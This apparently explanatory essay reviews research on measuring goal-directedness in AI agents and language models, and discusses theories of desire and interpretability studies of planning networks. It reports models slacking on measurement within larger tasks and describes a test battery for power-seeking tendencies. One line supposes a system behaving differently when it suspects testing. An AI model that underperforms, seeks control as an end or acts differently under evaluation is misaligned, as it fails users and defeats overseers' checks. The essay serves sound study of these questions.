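- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
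- **Plan and execute:** solve the same problem and build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- **Combined:** do all of this without being told the heights.

They also tested each part of the task separately, including measuring a single block, listing possible arrangements and building a specified tower. To estimate R_c for the tallest tower, they took the errors a model made when it only had to measure a block, added them to the true heights of a set of blocks, and worked out which two blocks the model would have chosen from those estimates. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the expected return of a model that measured as carefully within the task as it did outside it.

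The eight models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then, without taking more, built towers that were not the best ones.

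The formula is designed to distinguish goal-directedness from performance, and the two differed in these results. No model planned and built towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower.

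Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. When the tower reached a certain height, it fell down, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini family, models that rebuilt more also had higher goal-directedness scores. The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The similar rankings could also reflect a general skill at carrying out long tasks, which the separate tests would not measure.

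### What a low score can mean

The simplest alternative explanation is that models get worse as the text they handle gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this on the Gemini models by asking for each part of the task in turn within one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

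Their method also assumes that a model can see how the parts of a task fit together. The records suggest that models nearly always could, although some needed a hint that their first idea for the towers might not be the best. The method further assumes that short tests need less motivation than long tasks. If a model slacks on the short tests too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its goal-directedness score will be too high. Finally, they assume that results from tasks that divide neatly into parts are informative about tasks that don't.

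The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and taking ten measurements of every block conflicts with those goals. An apparent lack of motivation may then be a compromise between goals, much as people balance a task against saving energy.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five models, including GPT-4o. Telling a model that a task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced its effort and the quality of its work, while promises of money and other incentives had mixed effects. These results don't isolate motivation,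 because a model told that its effort makes no difference may be treating this as an instruction to do less.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their interest in each task, its value and challenge, and their mastery and fear of it. The ratings fell into two groups, roughly "want" and "able", but the two were strongly correlated (0.66). So even in the models' own reports, motivation is hard to separate from ability.

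The models tested on block-stacking are now well behind the best ones, and there seems to be no published repeat on newer models. Repeating the same tasks might not reveal much, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already so close to the maximum score that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short of it. That leaves almost no room to detect an improvement.

### Testing ability on the same item

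More recent work separates ability from inclination without needing a task that divides into parts. *DistressBench* (2026) grades language models' replies to people in crisis against a list of criteria. When a reply failed a criterion, the researchers showed the model that reply alongside one that met the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. They then told the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

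In cases accounting for 85 per cent of the lost marks, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion but hadn't judged it the better message. Cases where it couldn't tell the replies apart, even when given the criterion, accounted for only 4 per cent. However, recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, and the researchers say their test doesn't explain why the original replies left things out.

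Another option is to use questions so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do this to measure propensities, meaning systematic tendencies such as avoiding risk. More ability always helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. Their model therefore gives each question a band from b₁ to b₂, and a system with tendency θ is likely to succeed if θ falls inside it:

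P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and A scales the peak to 1. One example in the paper is a system that likes red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does. Varying the stakes can therefore locate the strength of a preference, as varying the probability that the door slammed did for the key.

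They used prompts to give 12 language models different degrees of four tendencies, and in most cases their estimates followed the prompts closely. Using a model's tendencies as well as its abilities slightly improved predictions of its success on six ordinary benchmarks, but only for benchmarks the predictor hadn't been trained on.

### Scoring a policy that gathers keys

We can apply both main measures to the room with the key. We look only at the policy's first choice, whether to fetch the key or try the door, and assume that trying a locked door ends the run with a value of 0. As before, going straight through an open door is worth 1 and reaching the goal with the key is worth 0.9. We also assume that separate tests have shown that the policy can do either.

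| Policy | Rooms | MEG for keys | MEG for the goal | Everitt's score for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key only if the door is locked | All locked | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Always takes the key | All locked | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Takes the key only if the door is locked | Half locked, half unlocked | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Always takes the key | Half locked, half unlocked | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.8 |

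In the locked rooms, both policies get the maximum score on everything. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result that explains this, for the version of MEG that searches for the best-fitting utility function. If a policy's choices can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the policy scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. They call the intermediate outcome a pseudo-terminal goal. The first choice in a locked room affects the goal only through the key, so even a policy aimed only at the goal must score at least as high for keys as for the goal.

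The scores separate in the mixed rooms because an open door lets a policy reach the goal without the key. The policy that always takes the key now scores higher for keys than for the goal. Its score on Everitt's measure falls to 0.8 because it earns 0.9 on average, while its abilities would allow 0.95 and random choices would earn 0.7. But the separation is mostly due to choosing rooms in which the two goals favour different actions.

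Even in the mixed rooms, the scores don't show whether the policy that always takes the key has keys as a final goal. Both measures require someone to name a goal, or at least choose variables, and that choice can change the result. If the observer allows goals such as "have the key if and only if the door is locked", the score of the policy that skips useless keys rises from 0 to 0.69 in the mixed rooms.

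A short list of candidate goals can make the problem look easier than it is. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) prompted a language model to act on one of four motives in a grid world: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. Classifiers trained on its behaviour identified the motive 98 to 100 per cent of the time. This shows that an agent told to maximise its resources behaves very differently from one told to hurry. But no agent in the study gathered wealth as a means to another goal, so the classifiers never had to distinguish this from seeking wealth for its own sake. The classifiers also did worse on behaviour generated by other language models.

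Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, come closer to testing whether a system seeks resources as an end. Their test materials cover 28 propensities, including one they call "power", the tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. They distinguish it from the need for power, a tendency to seek personal impact or control, but say this distinction may not hold for AI systems. Each question offers an action that serves the stated objective, an action that expresses the tendency, and a third that is wrong for some other reason. The first two options resemble the choice in an unlocked room, where the policy can either go to the goal or fetch the key.

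The battery comes without scores for any AI system. Romero and colleagues checked the questions by asking a second language model which levels of a tendency would lead to the right answer. Across the battery, the second model gave exactly the intended range for 30.5 per cent of questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. As in the unlocked room, a system that chooses control instead of the stated objective may still be using control as a means to another objective.

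## Whether the inner workings can settle what behaviour leaves open

A policy that looks up its moves in a table can behave exactly like one that works out its route to the key. Dennett and the realists disagree about whether both policies want the key. Even someone who thinks only behaviour counts has a reason to look inside a policy, because nobody can test it in every room.

### A machine that looks up its replies

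Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

The argument is about an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour. A very large team lists every conversation in which one side's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on the list that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

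This machine could reply sensibly to anything by searching a list, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of every clever thing it types. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence. Block would still call the machine unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without programmers, because he thinks searching a list is too simple a process to count as intelligent.

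Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different mechanisms inside. Block's argument excludes only certain kinds of processing, and Block admits being unable to say much about what the richer kinds have in common.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible. Anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly is making a claim about a concept, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. The objection rests on the number of possible conversations. Using an estimate by the psychologist George Miller, Block puts the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about 10³⁰, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number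 of particles in the universe.

Dennett responded in 1978 to an early version of the argument by suggesting an amended definition of intelligence, under which sensible replies count only if the system avoids an explosion in the amount of searching. Block notes that this concedes the main point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

As with the table of crates, the size of the list matters more as evidence of how a system works. A system that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject would need such a long list that it is almost certainly doing more than searching one. Small tasks don't give this assurance. In a room of 64 squares without crates, there are only about 250,000 ways to place the policy, the key and the door, so a table of the right moves would fit easily on a phone. A policy could use that table to play perfectly in all those rooms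 without working anything out.

Block's argument applies to wanting only if wanting also requires a certain kind of processing. If it does, a policy could fetch keys exactly as if it wanted them without wanting them. But the origin of the table might matter too. A Q-learner also looks up its choices in a table, but it fills in the entries from the results of its own moves. Learning the entries this way doesn't change how simple the processing is, which is what Block cares about, but it matters to some philosophers of desire.

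### One policy under several theories of desire

Suppose programmers train a policy by reinforcement learning in locked rooms, reward it only for reaching the goal, and then freeze its weights. In tests, it fetches the key even when the door is open. It goes round crates to get the key, and leaves it only when the detour would outweigh a kept bonus of 0.5. If the room has no key, it walks straight through an open door, so it can evidently tell open doors from locked ones. The question is whether it wants keys.

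According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that definition, this policy desires keys. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that such theories don't require a particular internal structure. A stored table that produced the same moves would therefore desire keys too.

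Critics think this makes desires too easy to have. Someone with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but doesn't usually desire to. Michael Smith's version avoids this problem by saying that a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and serves that way for that reason. *Desire* also describes a variant in which a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action. This variant handles the tennis case because causing a double fault is not the function of the player's belief.

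*On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes another example, from Graham Oddie. A demon puts a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach, provided he believes he can. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems odd to say that he wants them on. This is a good objection to saying that a policy wants keys because it grabs any key beside it. It is weaker against the policy described here, which makes detours for keys but stops when it would have to give up too much to get them.

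Fred Dretske's theory adds conditions about why the behaviour occurs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. For Dretske, the pecking counts as an action because an internal state causes it, and does so because of what the state indicates. The trained policy meets these conditions if one of its internal states indicates keys in the same way, but a table written by a programmer does not, because it isn't a product of learning.

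Butlin thinks these conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" because one of its internal patterns was correlated with pictures of pandas, yet it pursues no goal. Butlin therefore also requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it can favour an output because of what the output makes possible later. Reinforcement learning can do this. It reinforces picking up the key, which earns no reward itself, because the key leads to the goal. AlexNet's training doesn't meet the requirement, because its answers have no effect on which picture it sees next.

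As a result, two networks can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Programmers could train a second network to copy the key policy's moves from examples, and Butlin would count only the original as an agent. Freezing the original doesn't change this, because its past learning still explains its moves.

According to Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Action and pleasure are only common effects of desire. A creature that could neither move nor feel might therefore still have desires, while a frozen policy that no longer learns from reward may have none, however reliably it goes after keys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to accept if we rely on our ordinary idea of desire, which centres on actions and feelings. Schroeder instead argues from neuroscience that the brain's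 reward system is the common cause of the effects we associate with desire.

The table applies these theories to three systems that make identical moves.

| System | Desires keys (Stalnaker) | Performs actions (Dretske) | Is an agent (Butlin) | Has desires now (Schroeder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by reinforcement, then frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Network trained to copy that policy, then frozen | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
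| Table that a programmer wrote | Yes | No | No | No |

The answers in Schroeder's column depend on what counts as learning. Wang and colleagues froze the weights of their recurrent network and it kept learning from reward, so on Schroeder's theory it might still have had desires.

Schroeder and Stalnaker may also disagree about what the key policy desired during training. Training rewarded only reaching the goal, so Schroeder's theory suggests that the policy desired the goal and not keys. Under Stalnaker's theory, any policy with these dispositions desires keys, whatever its training rewarded.

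By Chalmers's test, most of this is a disagreement about the word "desire". All sides can agree that the policy makes the detour, that it learned by reinforcement and that it has stopped learning. These facts help us predict different things. We can use its dispositions to predict what it will do in other rooms. Because its weights are frozen, we can predict that it won't gradually give up useless keys, however often they reduce its reward. Its history would add nothing to our predictions if we knew all its dispositions, but in practice we never do, and the history is often easier to find out.

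### Plans inside a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. One careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned to play on 64-square grids with four boxes. Its programmers had not given it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. It behaved as if it planned, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before moving. But as we saw with the two-step task, a network can look like a planner by using clever stock responses.

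The researchers therefore trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network held for that square, but predicted far better than probes that used the board itself.

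Together, the readings formed paths that mostly connected boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, a shorter but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the readings matched its later actions better.

To test whether these plans controlled the agent's moves, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. Normally it took the short one. They edited the network's activity without changing the level. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped there. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level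 by the long route. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for pushing a box. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
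| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, and their success varied widely between patterns, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the probe patterns did much better in almost every comparison. The weakest result was for the box's route in the first layer.

The edits resemble the test with crates, except that the researchers blocked the route only in the network's plan. The agent then reached the same outcome by another route. This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, which its moves alone could not establish. It is much weaker evidence about the network's goal, because the edits changed how the agent reached the outcome but not the outcome itself, and the researchers didn't identify any internal state that gives the network the goal of getting boxes onto targets.

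*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network builds such plans. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its internal state. Connections between the channels encode how each move changes position, which is part of a model of the game. These connections extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and cancel its last few steps, so another path can take over.

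A mechanism like this is also evidence about what kind of agent the network is. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes only minimal agency to reinforcement learners in general, and a richer form to those that search ahead with a model of their environment. The Sokoban network seems to have learned at least part of such a model without anyone building one in. An observer who knows how the network backtracks also has some basis for predicting what it will do at a dead end unlike any in its training.

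### Moving the target

An earlier experiment came closer to editing a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that looked for cheese in mazes and identified 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese's position. The researchers edited these channels to send the network to other squares, and scored how likely the edited network was to follow the path to each chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better, so the researchers concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

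The edits may have changed only the network's information about where the cheese was, rather than its goal. A mouse that runs to an empty corner because it smells cheese there still wants cheese. To show that they had found the goal itself, researchers would have to make the network seek something else, such as a key, without changing its information about the maze.

A goal is easier to identify and change in systems that store it as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with written memories and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues put 25 such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a written sentence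 like this is the best candidate for the agent's desire. An experimenter could change the party to a bake sale in that sentence and leave every other memory as it was.

However, the written goal may not be all that guides the agent. The language model may have its own tendencies, like the one that may have drawn GPT-OSS-20B to a useless key, and reading the agent's goal file wouldn't reveal them.

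### What finding a goal would add

If researchers could find and edit a separate goal representation in a policy, they could predict the policy's behaviour in untested rooms. Suppose they have only locked rooms and look for internal activity that indicates whether the door is locked.

| What the researchers find | Prediction for an unlocked room |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the activity for "locked" makes the policy ignore the key | It leaves the key |
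| Suppressing that activity makes no difference, but suppressing a value attached to keys does | It fetches the key |
| Nothing in the network distinguishes locked doors from open ones | It fetches the key because it can't tell that the door is open |

If training included only locked rooms, the last result is quite likely, since nothing in training would have taught the network the distinction. These predictions could still fail, because an open door might activate part of the network that played no role in the locked rooms. Evidence from inside a network therefore also has to generalise. Building an unlocked room is also easier than analysing a network. Looking inside is more useful when a test is dangerous, or when a system might behave differently because it suspects it is being tested.

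Internal evidence can also distinguish Wiewiora's two Q-learners, which nobody could tell apart by watching. One receives a bonus for picking up the key and gives the bonus back at the door, while the other starts with high estimates of the key's value. After training, the entry for going through the door with the key is 0.5 in the bonus learner's table and 1 in the other's. But both tables contain only estimates of future reward, not a reward function, so we still need to know which rewards each learner receives before we can say that one "wants" keys and the other only knows their value.

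A policy may have goal-like dispositions even if researchers look for a goal representation and don't find one. The researchers may have used the wrong tool. On one size of grid, for example, Arghal and colleagues identified only 39.1 per cent of squares with a linear probe, but 75.7 per cent with a more flexible one. The goal may also be spread across many mechanisms or, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, lie partly outside the system.

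The stored table is the extreme case. Someone could read every entry without finding anything that represents a goal, yet the policy would still go round crates to reach the key. A realist such as Fodor could reasonably conclude that the policy doesn't want the key, but would be wrong to predict that it will leave the key alone. Reading the table would show which arrangements of crates it doesn't cover.

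### How behaviour gives inner states their labels

A sceptic can reply that researchers need behaviour to identify a goal inside a network. In the Sokoban probes, for example, Bush and colleagues could label the squares only after watching what the agent did for the rest of the level. They call a pattern "never" because it tends to occur when the agent won't step on that square again.

Whether a value is positive or negative also doesn't show whether a network seeks or avoids something. The negative values that Taufeeque and colleagues found count against a path because the network drops paths that contain them. Another network could give worse paths higher numbers and choose the lowest, and it would behave exactly like one that gives better paths higher numbers and chooses the highest. If researchers found the number −1 attached to the goal, they couldn't tell whether the network sought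 the goal or avoided it until they knew how the number affected its moves. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their reversed planner can therefore also arise inside the network.

Evidence from inside can add something new even though, as the sceptic says, the labels depend on behaviour. People calibrated thermometers at temperatures they could recognise, such as those of melting ice and boiling water, and then used them to measure others. Similarly, Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on different ones. The plans they read also seemed to adapt in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared. Their edits also made the agent take routes it didn't normally take, which just relabelling its past behaviour could not have done.

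Researchers would need more than a correlation with keys to call an internal pattern a desire for keys, because the pattern might only indicate that a key is present or would be useful. They could test this by suppressing everything in the network that indicates a locked door or another use for the key. It would be reasonable to call the pattern a desire for keys if it still caused detours to fetch keys after that suppression, and if suppressing the pattern itself stopped those detours without making the policy worse at finding its way.
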